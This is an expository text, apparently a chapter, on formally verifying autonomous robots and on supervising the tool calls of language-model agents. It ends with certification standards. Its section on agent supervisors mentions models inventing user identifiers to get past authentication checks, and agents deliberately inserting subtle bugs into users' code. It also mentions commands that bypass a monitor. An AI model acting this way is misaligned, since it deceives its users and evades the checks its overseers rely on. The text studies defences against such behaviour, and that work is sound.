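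Dennis describes contracts for a rover that searches a disaster area. A vision system detects obstacles, and an infrared sensor detects heat sources that might be trapped people. A *goal agent* chooses where to go, a planner computes routes, and a *plan execution agent* picks a route and monitors the battery. The contracts are written in first-order logic, which, unlike AJPF's property language, can express "for every position".

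Two rules link them. In the first, C↓ means that component C receives an input, C↑ that it emits an output, and φ is any statement about variables that C does not update:

(assumption of C ∧ C↓ ∧ φ) → ♢(guarantee of C ∧ C↑ ∧ φ)

A component that receives an input while its assumption holds will eventually emit an output that meets its guarantee, and will leave everything else unchanged. Under the second rule, if C1 emits an output and C2 takes input from C1, then C2 receives that output.

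The goal agent's contract is:

- **Inputs:** the vision system, the heat sensor and the plan execution agent.
- **Updates:** the target position g.
- **Assumption:** none.
- **Guarantee:** if g is not the charging position, it is one of the candidate positions and no candidate is hotter. Also, g is the charging position exactly when the rover needs to recharge.

The property that the team derived is that if all the routes the planner offers are longer than the battery allows, then eventually either the current plan leads to the charging position or there is no route to it. The derivation runs roughly as follows:

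1. The plan execution agent receives the routes, finds them all too long and sends a recharge message.
2. The goal agent receives the message and makes the charging position the target.
3. The planner receives the new target. Its contract guarantees that every route it offers contains the target, and the first rule guarantees that the target does not change while it works.
4. The plan execution agent receives the new routes and follows one, unless there are none.

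The formula printed for this property ends with "the set of plans is not empty", but it should end with "is empty" to match the English sentence. This is presumably a misprint, because the property as printed would hold whenever the planner had any route.

Even the correct version guarantees only that the rover eventually has a plan to go to the charger, so a rover whose battery dies on the way still satisfies it. To rule that out, the engineers would need another contract requiring the rover to turn back while it still has enough charge for the return journey.

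The first rule is also stricter than it looks. A planner's contract would not normally list the battery charge among the things the planner updates, so the rule, read literally, implies that planning leaves the charge unchanged. But a real battery drains while the planner works. Engineers could handle this by adding a margin for the charge used during planning.

A contract can also be impossible to meet. If the heat sensor has found no candidates and the rover doesn't need to recharge, no target satisfies the goal agent's guarantee. Since the contract has no assumption that excludes this case, the rules would let someone prove that it never occurs. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, give a route-choosing agent a contract with a similar fault. The chosen route must be strictly shorter than every other route, so the agent can't meet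 its contract when two routes round a boulder tie for shortest. Checking a contract against a few cases like these takes minutes and is worth doing before spending hours proving that a program meets it.

### When the proof is narrower than the contract

The goal agent's contract covers every possible position, but AJPF can't check a program for all of them. The team proved in AJPF that the agent goes to the charger when it believes it needs to recharge and otherwise picks the hottest candidate, but only for specific positions written into the simulated environment. The derived property therefore rests on a general statement that the team verified only for examples. The gap may be easy to close here, because the agent seems to use positions only as labels and compare only heat, but someone still has to show that it treats all positions alike.

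Work on another inspection rover shows that a more general proof can require a simpler model. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes 28 requirements written for the rover and verified with Kind2, a model checker, and Rodin, a tool for proofs in the modelling language Event-B. According to *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Kind2 could not verify the planner's requirements on the detailed Simulink model for grids larger than 4 × 4. The Event-B proof covers grids of any size, but it applies to a simplified planner.

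The August 2026 version of *A Compositional Approach* makes contracts more practical for robots that run on ROS. Its tool, VANDA, reads a contract and generates a runtime monitor for its guarantees. The paper gives rules for components in a chain, for one component that feeds several others, and for several that feed one. The last rule also assumes that outputs persist once a component has produced them. Without this assumption, the vision system might report a clear path now and the heat sensor a target ten seconds later, when the path is no longer clear, so both "eventually" guarantees would be met even though the two conditions never held at the same time.

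The framework lets engineers choose how to verify each component, but it doesn't formally link the contract language to every verification method. A person may therefore have to judge whether an AJPF result or a set of tests shows that the contract holds. In the rover example, the mismatch between the general statement and the specific positions arose at this step.

### The Curiosity rover: several tools without a joint theorem

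*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* verifies each part of a simulated Mars rover with a tool suited to that part, but does not derive a property of the whole rover. The rover patrols a set of waypoints and must skip any with high radiation.

- AJPF showed that whenever the agent orders a move to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there.
- Dafny showed that the agent chooses no action before the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and that the rover is never at waypoint B while radiation there is too high.
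- FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes, showed that each order to the wheels, arm or mast reaches the right software and eventually gets a result.

The results support one another informally. The AJPF property can hold only if orders to move eventually produce a report of arrival, and the FDR4 result covers the communication part of that assumption. But the FDR4 model does not include the possibility of the wheels getting stuck in sand, and the researchers left a formal link between the results for future work.

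The Dafny model contains its own version of the agent's decisions, separate from the Gwendolen program, and the study does not prove that both make the same decisions. The model also conveniently assumes that radiation at waypoint B decays with time, so a rover that waits for the level to drop before driving there remains safe. If the radiation could rise again while the rover was parked at B, the property would fail whatever the agent decided.

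Adding a safeguard can also undermine a result about another component. *Verification for space robotics*, a second account of the rover by Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, describes a monitor that intercepts wheel commands and checks them against a speed limit of 10 for turns and 15 for straight lines. The limits are arbitrary numbers based on simulator tests. If the monitor withholds a command that the rover needs to reach a waypoint, the rover never gets there, and the AJPF property no longer holds for the complete system. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the agent could use the monitor's error report to change its plan, but the AJPF check would then have to include the new plans.

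### Methods that correct one another

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) applied a formal model, simulation and physical experiments to the same behaviour, BERT 2's table-leg handover, instead of using one method per component. The simulator ran the robot's real code with a simulated co-worker.

The method is most useful when the results conflict. Suppose the model checker shows that the robot releases the leg only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right, but in one simulated test the robot lets go while the hand is too low. The formal model may leave out something the code does, the simulated hand sensor may be wrong, or the model and the test may define "right position" differently. The engineers correct the cause and run both checks again.

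Experiments reveal mistakes that a formal model can miss. If a volunteer holds the leg firmly and the robot doesn't let go, the rule may be correct but the grip threshold may be too high for that person's hands. A formal model that takes "the grip is right" as an input can't reveal this.

Agreement between the methods is more convincing when they could have failed independently. A proof about a model, a test of the code and an experiment with people have different blind spots, but they all check the same written requirement. If that requirement doesn't cover a second person reaching for the leg, the robot can pass all three checks with that danger undetected. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues also list extending this approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

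### How much confidence the results give together

Many people would expect a proof to count for more than a test. In their 2019 paper on space robotics, Farrell and colleagues point out that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction of the system, whereas engineers can test the code that will actually run. They therefore have more confidence in a component if several methods have examined it. (AJPF is a partial exception, since it checks the agent's real code.)

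They tried to express this as a number. Their rover has four components, and for each they counted which of three kinds of method could be applied:

| Component | Testing | Simulation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | yes | no | no |
| Planner | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan-choosing agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware interface | yes | yes | no |

Nine of the twelve cells contain "yes", which gives a confidence score of 75%. The researchers called this an outline and intended to investigate it further.

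The score has a basic problem because it counts methods without considering what they found or how thoroughly anyone applied them. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar table without the hardware interface and doesn't calculate a score. That score would be seven out of nine, or 78%, so leaving a component out of the analysis would have raised confidence in the robot.

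A conclusion that rests on a chain of contracts can fail if any one of them fails, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose that on a given mission the vision system breaks its contract with probability 1%, and the planner and the agent with probability 0.01% each. The sum is 1.02%. A perfect proof about the agent would lower it to 1.01%, while halving the vision system's failures would lower it to 0.52%.

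These figures are invented, and real ones are difficult to estimate. If a component completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes 300 faultless trials to support a rate below 1% and 30,000 to support one below 0.01%, provided the trials resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Few research robots complete that many. A proof has no comparable failure rate, because the doubts about it are whether its assumptions, the model and the tool are correct, and engineers have to use judgement to estimate how likely that is.

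### What a belief is worth when a neural network supplies it

The vision system has only one "yes" in the table because it may contain a learned component. Cardoso and colleagues verify the planner in Event-B and the agent with Gwendolen, but they expect to test the detection component because they think a learned part cannot be formally verified. The detection component's contract is still as exact as the others, and requires it to detect any obstacle on the grid. The rest of the proof assumes that it does.

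The contracts also show that a network can be wrong in two ways. As the paper words them, the detection component guarantees that it reports every real obstacle, while the planner assumes that every reported obstacle is real. Neither property implies the other. A network that reports obstacles everywhere satisfies the guarantee but leaves the planner with no routes, and the rover would drive into a wall if the network reported no obstacles, even though that satisfies the assumption. The chain needs both properties, but reporting every real obstacle matters more for safety.

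AJPF can still help when perceptions are unreliable. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, the proof about when the search robot may leave also covers false camera reports. If the camera misses a person under the rubble, the robot may believe that the area is empty and leave without violating the property. From the proof, engineers know exactly what the agent will do with a wrong report, but not how often reports are wrong.

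Multiplying error rates does not give the risk of a missed obstacle, because a network's errors on consecutive images are not independent. If they were, a network that misses an obstacle in 1% of images would miss it ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 10²⁰. But consecutive images of a grey sofa against a grey wall are nearly identical, so a network that misses the sofa once will probably keep missing it, and ten reports of "no obstacle" may provide little more evidence than one.

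Neural-network verification can rule out some of these errors. For example, if the network correctly classifies a photograph of a chair, a verification tool may be able to prove that it still reports `obstacle` when every pixel changes by up to 2%. That proof covers more variations than anyone could test one at a time. It doesn't cover a different chair, or the same chair from behind, because those images differ by far more than 2%. To prove the whole contract, engineers would need a mathematical definition of all the images that show an obstacle, but they use a neural network largely because nobody has such a definition.

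Researchers have applied this combined approach to a working design for an underwater vehicle, described in a 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues. The vehicle uses sonar to follow pipes or cables on the seabed, and neural networks label the parts of each sonar image. Researchers verified properties of the networks and some aspects of the complete control loop, and added simulation and runtime monitoring. The report lists uncertainty about the environment and the vehicle's partial view of it as open problems.

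Engineers can work around the missing definition by stating how accurate the network has to be, proving the rest of the robot safe under that condition, and measuring how often the network meets it. The two-rule robot needed 0.8 metres to stop, and its threshold was one metre. If a network estimates the distance, the robot stops in time as long as the estimate is less than 20 centimetres too long. This condition compares the estimated distance with the true one, so engineers can check it on recorded images for which they know the true distance. Researchers have used this approach for lane tracking and for a farm robot that follows rows of corn.

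The result is then partly a proof and partly a measurement. If the estimate was good enough in 9,990 of 10,000 recorded images, the proof applies to those 9,990 but not to the other ten. An engineer should look at those ten individually, because errors in ten consecutive images of the same glass door are more dangerous than ten scattered errors.

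## Verified rule-based supervisors for robots and language-model agents

Engineers can measure a neural network's errors to learn how often a proof will fail to apply, but this doesn't help the robot when that happens. Another design leaves the unverified controller in charge of ordinary operation and adds a small verified supervisor that can block or replace its commands. Control engineers have long used a version called the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do everything the capable one does.

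Ethical governors were an earlier form of the idea, based on explicit rules. In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed one for armed military robots. It would withhold permission to fire if firing would break the encoded laws of war. Cardoso, Dennis and others implemented ethical governors as BDI agents in 2021, but did not connect them to the procedures that safety engineers follow.

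### Safe-ROS: a verified agent that can stop the robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) uses a BDI agent as the safety instrumented function for a robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Chemical plants, oil and gas installations and nuclear sites already use safety instrumented functions. Each one monitors for a particular hazard and responds in a set way, for example by closing a valve when the pressure is too high.

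The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled vehicle with a laser scanner. Its control system is ordinary ROS navigation software, which estimates the robot's position on a map, plans a route and sends speed commands. Sensor noise or a wrong position estimate can make it drive unsafely, and the team did not try to verify it. The separate safety system enforces one requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The Gwendolen agent has a single plan:

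```
+too_close : { True } <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

A Java program gives the agent the belief `too_close` if the smallest distance in the laser scan is below 0.05 metres. The agent then sends a stop request and, after that, records the belief `stopped`. An "orchestrator" between the navigation software and the motors replaces speed commands with zero speed if the agent has requested a stop, and otherwise passes them on unchanged.

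The team wrote the requirement in FRET, a tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic, and checked it in AJPF as

□(B too_close → ♢ B stopped)

"Immediately" became "eventually" because AJPF can't express deadlines. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a timed model, as the platooning team did.

The formula is also weak because the agent's own plan adds `stopped` straight after the stop request, so the belief shows only that the agent sent the request. In addition, the printed environment model supplies either `stopped` or nothing at each step, never `too_close`. Unless unprinted code supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes it is too close in any run, and AJPF would accept the formula even without the plan. Adding a random choice for `too_close` would fix this, and checking that a deliberately broken agent fails verification would be an easy way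 to find such mistakes.

The team used Dafny to prove that the orchestrator changes every speed command to zero after a stop request and otherwise passes every command through unchanged. The real orchestrator is a Python program, so the proof concerns a hand-written model of it. The model sends a zero command only in response to a new speed command. If the navigation software froze just after sending a command to drive forward, a stop request would change a variable but send nothing to the motors. The real robot might still stop, since many motor controllers stop the motors when commands cease, but the proof doesn't cover that behavior.

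The model and the paper's description also differ on how a stop ends. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but the printed agent code never sends that message. In the description, the robot resumes driving once no new stop requests arrive.

In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent stopped it so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep its routes further from obstacles, but the agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped in every case, but the paper doesn't report the number of cases or how far from the obstacles it stopped. The trials show that the parts work together, but they don't provide a failure rate.

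Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a complete design would give the safety system its own computer and sensors, whereas their prototype shares the laser scanner and the computer with the navigation software. The prototype keeps some software diversity, since the agent runs in Java outside ROS while the navigation software uses Python and C++. They also say that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, but they plan to use the agent for harder responses, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

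### Explaining a refusal

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes sending all the robot's information through a BDI agent and a companion component called the Explainer. The Explainer stores sensor readings, the beliefs they led to and the plans those beliefs triggered. These records could help an operator find out why, for example, a robot has stopped in a waste store.

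The paper works through two questions about a rover that patrols a store of radioactive drums. The operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, and the Explainer answers that the sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The Explainer has the agent do a dry run of the instruction, then reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow.

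Such a dry run would let people without training in logic test a safety rule. But it covers only one instruction in one situation, while AJPF covers every situation its environment model can produce. It also requires changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, so somebody would have to show that the agent refuses the same instructions in operation as in the dry run.

The agent in this architecture directs the rover instead of supervising another controller. The same records could help explain a supervisor's interventions, but sending everything through one component conflicts with the separation that Safe-ROS aims for. A sensible compromise would let the Explainer read the safety system's records but not send it anything. The authors had not yet implemented the proposed design. The evidence on which explanations people prefer comes partly from two studies with 30 and 38 participants.

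### Rules for the tool calls of language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model acts by calling tools, for example to send an email, run a program or cancel a booking. These calls are explicit, so a supervisor can inspect each one before it takes effect, even though the model has no explicit beliefs or plans to check.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. This one makes an agent ask before it transfers money to anyone outside the family:

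```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the trigger event occurs, the rule applies if every condition after `check` is true. The supervisor can then ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action, or ask the language model to reconsider, which returns the decision to the component the rule is meant to control.

The conditions are ordinary Python functions, which Wang and colleagues tested but did not prove anything about. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs in response. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches the data if one excludes 58 programs, from two categories, that were found on inspection to lack the flaw the agent had been told to include. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, which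 leak secrets indirectly, for example through a program's running time.

For self-driving software, rules adopted from earlier work prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios tested. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they prevented violations in five of the eight. One of o1's household-robot rules banned all pouring, even to water a plant, and another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Checking the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average in the coding and household-robot tests, where whole runs took 10 to 25 seconds.

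*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) added a proof. A language model turns a written request, such as a ban on sending emails outside the company, into a Python function and a contract for it. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets its contract for every permitted input, and returns any error to the language model for another attempt. The proof would not reveal a misunderstanding that affects both the function and the contract, so Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check the contract.

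During operation, a language model also reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs. One of the team's own prompts shows how this can go wrong. Its sample text gives Alex's email address but only Dona's name, yet the sample output includes an address for Dona. If the model invented a company address, a correct function would approve it, even if the email tool then sent the message somewhere else.

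VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks on four language models to zero, but so did a language model that judged each action without any verified code. In a test of VeriGuard's separate steps, no attacks succeeded even before the team added formal verification. The experiments therefore don't show that the proof stopped any attacks, although it could still matter for untested inputs. VeriGuard's measured advantage was that agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks than with the language-model judge.

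### Checking plans and effects as well as single calls

Checking each tool call separately can't reveal whether an agent is heading for a dead end. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that runtime monitors guarantee safety only for the next step or a few steps ahead. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the language model write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The Dafny verifier checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. In the paper's example, a plan looks up an airline booking, confirms that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The verifier rejects the plan because it never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights.

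The language model may still depart from a verified plan, or fail to produce one within the allowed number of attempts. A runtime monitor therefore checks each call against the same rules and blocks violations, and the plan shows the agent how to continue. With the plan and monitor together, the agent followed the rules on all 207 test tasks. This result was almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that He and colleagues use to measure compliance. It is weak evidence that those specifications, which a language model drafted and people corrected, capture the written policy. The improvement in completed tasks is stronger evidence for the method.

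Coding agents pose a further problem, because a short command can start a program that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It infers simpler actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from these requests, then applies rules written in Lean. The changes become permanent only if the rules permit them.

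The rules depend on labels that follow the data. Suppose an agent may upload a public report but not a confidential inventory:

1. The agent uploads the report, and the supervisor allows it.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. The supervisor allows this too, but the report's label changes from "public" to "sensitive".
3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command as before, and the supervisor blocks it.

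Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, among other things, that the order of the rules doesn't matter and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. Users can state a requirement, such as no network access after the agent reads a sensitive file, and prove that their rules enforce it. The proofs assume that the inferred actions are correct. The team tested the inference with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, and assumed that the operating system and recording software work correctly.

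| Test | Unsafe behaviour | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | The agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without rules, and none with them | Completed safe tasks fell from 59% to 54% |
| Miculicich and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success fell from 52% to 0% | Completed tasks under attack rose from 42% to 63% |
| Miculicich and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Attack success fell from 50% to 0% | Completed tasks under attack fell from 89% to 85% |
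| He and colleagues, 207 tool-use tasks | Compliance was 100%, against at most 93% for other methods | Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 points above the best other method |
| Sistla and colleagues, coding agents | The supervisor blocked every attack within its scope | It wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another |

The rows cover different tasks and models, so readers can't use them to rank the methods. Newer models have replaced those in the first three rows, which also makes the exact percentages less useful than the mechanisms.

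### When a supervisor is enough

In principle, a supervisor can make a system safe whatever the main controller does. Let R be a set of states, none of them dangerous, such that:

- from every state in R, the fallback action keeps the system in R, whatever the surroundings do;
- the supervisor approves a command only if every state that could result is in R, and otherwise uses the fallback.

If the system starts in R, it stays there, because every step is either an approved command or the fallback. The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses commands, so it holds whether the controller is a neural network, a language model or an attacker.

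For the nuclear robot, R has to take speed into account. With the 0.3-second delay and braking of 1 metre per second squared from the earlier example, a robot can stop within 5 cm only at speeds below about 14 cm per second. These are not the Scout Mini's figures, but a fixed distance is insufficient for any robot without a speed limit. The laser scanner also measures distance from itself, not from the robot's bumper. Unless the software corrects for this, an obstacle 5 cm from the bumper reads as more than 5 cm away, and `too_close` is triggered too late.

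The argument also requires every relevant command to pass through the supervisor. Any ROS component can normally publish on any channel, so one that sent speeds directly to the motors would bypass the Safe-ROS orchestrator. For a coding agent, a rule that searches program text for a particular delete command misses a program that deletes files some other way. Tether avoids that problem by recording what a program does. It can't follow data through a database or a background process, but it can detect and block access to them. It also can't recognise harm that breaks no rule about data or privileges, such as a subtle bug that an agent deliberately adds to the user's own code.

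Even a supervisor that receives every command needs correct information about the situation. *LabGuard* (2026) turns laboratory rules into runtime checks, one of which stops a robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach. If the bleach is mislabeled, the check will probably allow the mixture. In Safe-ROS, a fault in the shared laser scanner could give wrong data to both the navigation software and the supervisor.

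Software agents can receive false information from an attacker or from the language model. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules about past events depend on records that an attacker may be able to write to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes models that invent user identifiers to get past authentication checks. *NOMOS* (2026) reduces this risk by taking facts only from real tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's claims. Its checks take microseconds and need no language model. However, the paper warns that a supervisor without judgement also enforces a defective rule exactly as written.

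Finally, the fallback has to be safe. Benjumea and colleagues note that a robot may stop in a hazardous place, and a drone can't simply switch off its motors. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that is meant to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. This is much harder than stopping because the drone has to navigate without satellite positioning.

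Blocking a software agent can also leave a task half finished. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and a rule then forbids the new booking, the customer has no flight. In the VeriGuard trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 38% of their tasks when the supervisor simply blocked bad actions. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62%, but 12% of attacks then succeeded. Sending that message and also blocking the offending tool call gave 63% completion and no successful attacks. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between safety and task success, whereas *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark where blocking improved both, because the forbidden actions would have spoiled the task anyway. A supervisor's effect on task success therefore depends heavily on what the agent can do after a refusal.

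Supporters of the design can reply that these conditions are still much easier to check than the controller. The Safe-ROS agent has one plan, and the Dafny model of the orchestrator is about 25 lines long. A language model is opaque, and *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that developers replace such models within months, so an argument about a particular model soon goes out of date. An argument about the supervisor could remain valid after the model is replaced.

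The reply is a good one, but it applies only if the evidence for the supervisor is independent of the controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this independence. For example, engineers might measure how often the supervisor misses an obstacle while the old navigation software is driving. If the new software drives closer to glass walls, which laser scanners detect badly, the supervisor will miss obstacles more often even though nobody has changed it.

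Keeping the supervisor small also limits what it can do. A hardware cut-off would be simpler than a BDI agent for a stop at 5 cm, and easier to trust. An agent is worthwhile when the safe response depends on the situation, such as when the robot must choose a route to the door. The supervisor then needs a map and a position estimate, and if it gets them from the navigation software, its safety again depends on the component it is supposed to supervise.

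## What certification asks of a verified agent

A company that wants to use a robot with a verified agent or supervisor has to convince an outside body that the whole robot is safe enough. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with the regulations that apply to it, and describes this check as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. Regulators rely on standards, which set out how applicants can demonstrate compliance.

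A certifier rarely judges a proof on its own. The applicant also supplies an analysis of what could go wrong, the requirements that follow from it, the design, and the results of tests and reviews. Many industries expect the applicant to combine these into an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof about an agent supports one claim in that argument, usually that the decision software meets a particular requirement. The applicant needs other evidence that the requirement is the right one, that the proof applies to the software installed on the machine, and that the rest of the machine behaves as the proof assumes.

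### From a hazard to a claim in an assurance case

In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues followed this chain for the inspection rover mentioned earlier, which has 28 written requirements. The rover drives around an indoor grid, visits hot spots and returns to a charger. The team wrote the rover's decision-making components in the modelling languages Lustre and Event-B rather than as a BDI program, but a Gwendolen agent would need the same chain of evidence.

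The team's analysis produced 25 hazards. The table follows one of them.

| Step | What the team produced |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The rover runs out of battery, which leads to its loss |
| Mitigation | The charger has a fixed position, so the software can estimate whether the charge covers the trip to the next target and on to the charger |
| Requirement R1 | The rover shall not run out of battery |
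| Restricted English in FRET | Navigation shall always satisfy battery > 0 |
| Formal property | H(battery > 0), where H means "at every point up to now" |
| Proof | Kind2 derived R1 from the contracts of the battery monitor and the hardware interface in under 20 seconds |
| Claim | The navigation system meets R1, which supports the argument that the rover will not run out of battery |

The last step needs four supporting claims: the formal requirement matches the English one, the tools are trustworthy, the versions of the design in different tools agree, and the result is valid given its assumptions about other components. Kind2's proof supports only the last claim. For the others, the team relied partly on people comparing two documents side by side.

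A smaller requirement, R1.2, shows why the English needs to be checked against the logic. In English, the rover has to select the charging station "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The formal version checks the target only at the step where the flag changes from false to true. If the flag then stays true for ten steps and the target switches to a hot spot at the second, the formula still holds. Bourbouh and colleagues explain this feature of FRET, so they may have intended it, but a reviewer who reads only the English could approve a weaker requirement than she thinks. The contract printed for R1 is also mislabeled as R1.2. This is harmless in a paper but could matter in an assurance case, which uses such labels to connect hazards to proofs.

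The proof of R1 also assumes that the estimates of battery consumption are correct. The team therefore added a recovery measure that makes the rover abandon its task and return to the charger if it uses more charge than expected.

Bourbouh and colleagues could not prove that the rover as a whole never hits an obstacle, because they had no model of the vision system. They proved only that the planner's routes avoid the obstacles the planner knows about. They call their assurance case interim because nobody had built the full system. The diagrams in the assurance case mark the claims that still lack support, so a certifier can see what is missing without working it out from the proofs.

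The work took four experts in formal methods, and they combined the tools' results in a largely ad hoc way. The choice of tools also changed the design. For example, the team replaced grid coordinates with single numbers, which were simpler for the tools to handle. A company that begins verification after finishing its robot can't easily make such changes.

### Standards that give credit for proofs

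DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. It grades software from Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Every level except E has objectives that the software must meet. *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods*, an experience report from Collins Aerospace, counts 69 objectives for the most critical software, though the usual count for Level A is 71. Of the 69, 42 concern verification and validation. Engineers traditionally meet most of these through reviews and tests.

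A supplement, DO-333, lets an applicant use formal analysis for many of these objectives instead. It sets several conditions:

- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The applicant must state and justify every assumption.
- If proofs replace tests of detailed requirements, the applicant must show that the requirements account for everything the code does. Otherwise the code might do something extra that no requirement mentions and no proof examines.

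Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory.

AJPF's property language meets the condition on notation fairly well. Soundness is harder to establish because AJPF misses beliefs that appear and disappear within one reasoning cycle, and programmers can set JPF to ignore some variables when it compares states. If an ignored variable affects what the agent does later, the search may skip a run that breaks the requirement. An applicant would have to rule this out for each program. The environment model counts as an assumption, so the applicant would also have to justify every perception or sequence of perceptions the model leaves out.

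Collins Aerospace has used model checkers to automate peer review and test-case generation for crew alerts, flight controls and cockpit displays. Industry already uses formal tools for certification work, then, but on conventional avionics rather than on software that takes over a pilot's decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), an early version of the certification framework, points out that DO-178C and its supplements contain relatively little about autonomous operation.

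IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems on the ground, including those in factories and process plants. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof for checking software at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A developer may choose other techniques but must justify omitting a highly recommended one.

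The same edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. It describes the technique only loosely, so an assessor could apply the advice to the satellite agent that switched fuel lines after a rupture. The developer would then have to justify the agent's basic purpose before anyone looked at the proof. The Safe-ROS supervisor would be easier to justify because it can only stop the robot.

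### Qualifying a research model checker

Certifiers also need a reason to trust the verification tool. Fisher and colleagues note that when a model checker succeeds, it usually reports only that the requirement holds, without giving the full argument.

DO-178C requires an applicant to qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required activity if nobody checks the tool's output, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how. The effort depends on what the tool's errors could do. A code generator could put a fault into the aircraft's software, so it may need the strictest level, TQL-1. A model checker can only miss a fault that is already there, so it normally needs the lightest, TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is Level A or B and the applicant also uses the checker's results to skip some other activity, such as a separate review.

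At TQL-5, the applicant would have to specify what AJPF should do in this project, fix its version and settings, list its known faults and limits, and show by testing that it meets the specification. The applicant would not need a record of how AJPF was developed. A sensible test set would include correct agents that AJPF should accept and small agents with known faults, such as an endless loop in which a goal never succeeds. TQL-4 adds documentation of the tool's own requirements and architecture, which research groups seldom maintain. At either level, the applicant would have to reassess each new version, including changes to JPF, which other people develop.

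This looks manageable for a well-funded project. The agent's interpreter is a bigger problem because it runs on the aircraft and therefore counts as flight software, not as a tool. For a Level A function, the applicant would have to meet the full list of objectives for the interpreter, the Java virtual machine beneath it, and the agent's plans. IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction between tools that check software and software that runs on the machine. A developer could avoid the interpreter by translating the verified plans into a language with an established certification route, but would then have to show that the translation behaves like the original.

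### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The manufacturer of a conventional aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot and can assume that a qualified crew will fly the aircraft. If software makes the pilot's decisions, the manufacturer also has to provide evidence about those decisions. Around 2011, UK policy required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety and operational standards as manned ones.

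Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, therefore tried to check an agent against the rules that pilots follow. The UK's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) traces the difficulty of formalising them to passages that have several possible readings. The team chose three fairly clear rules:

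- Two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

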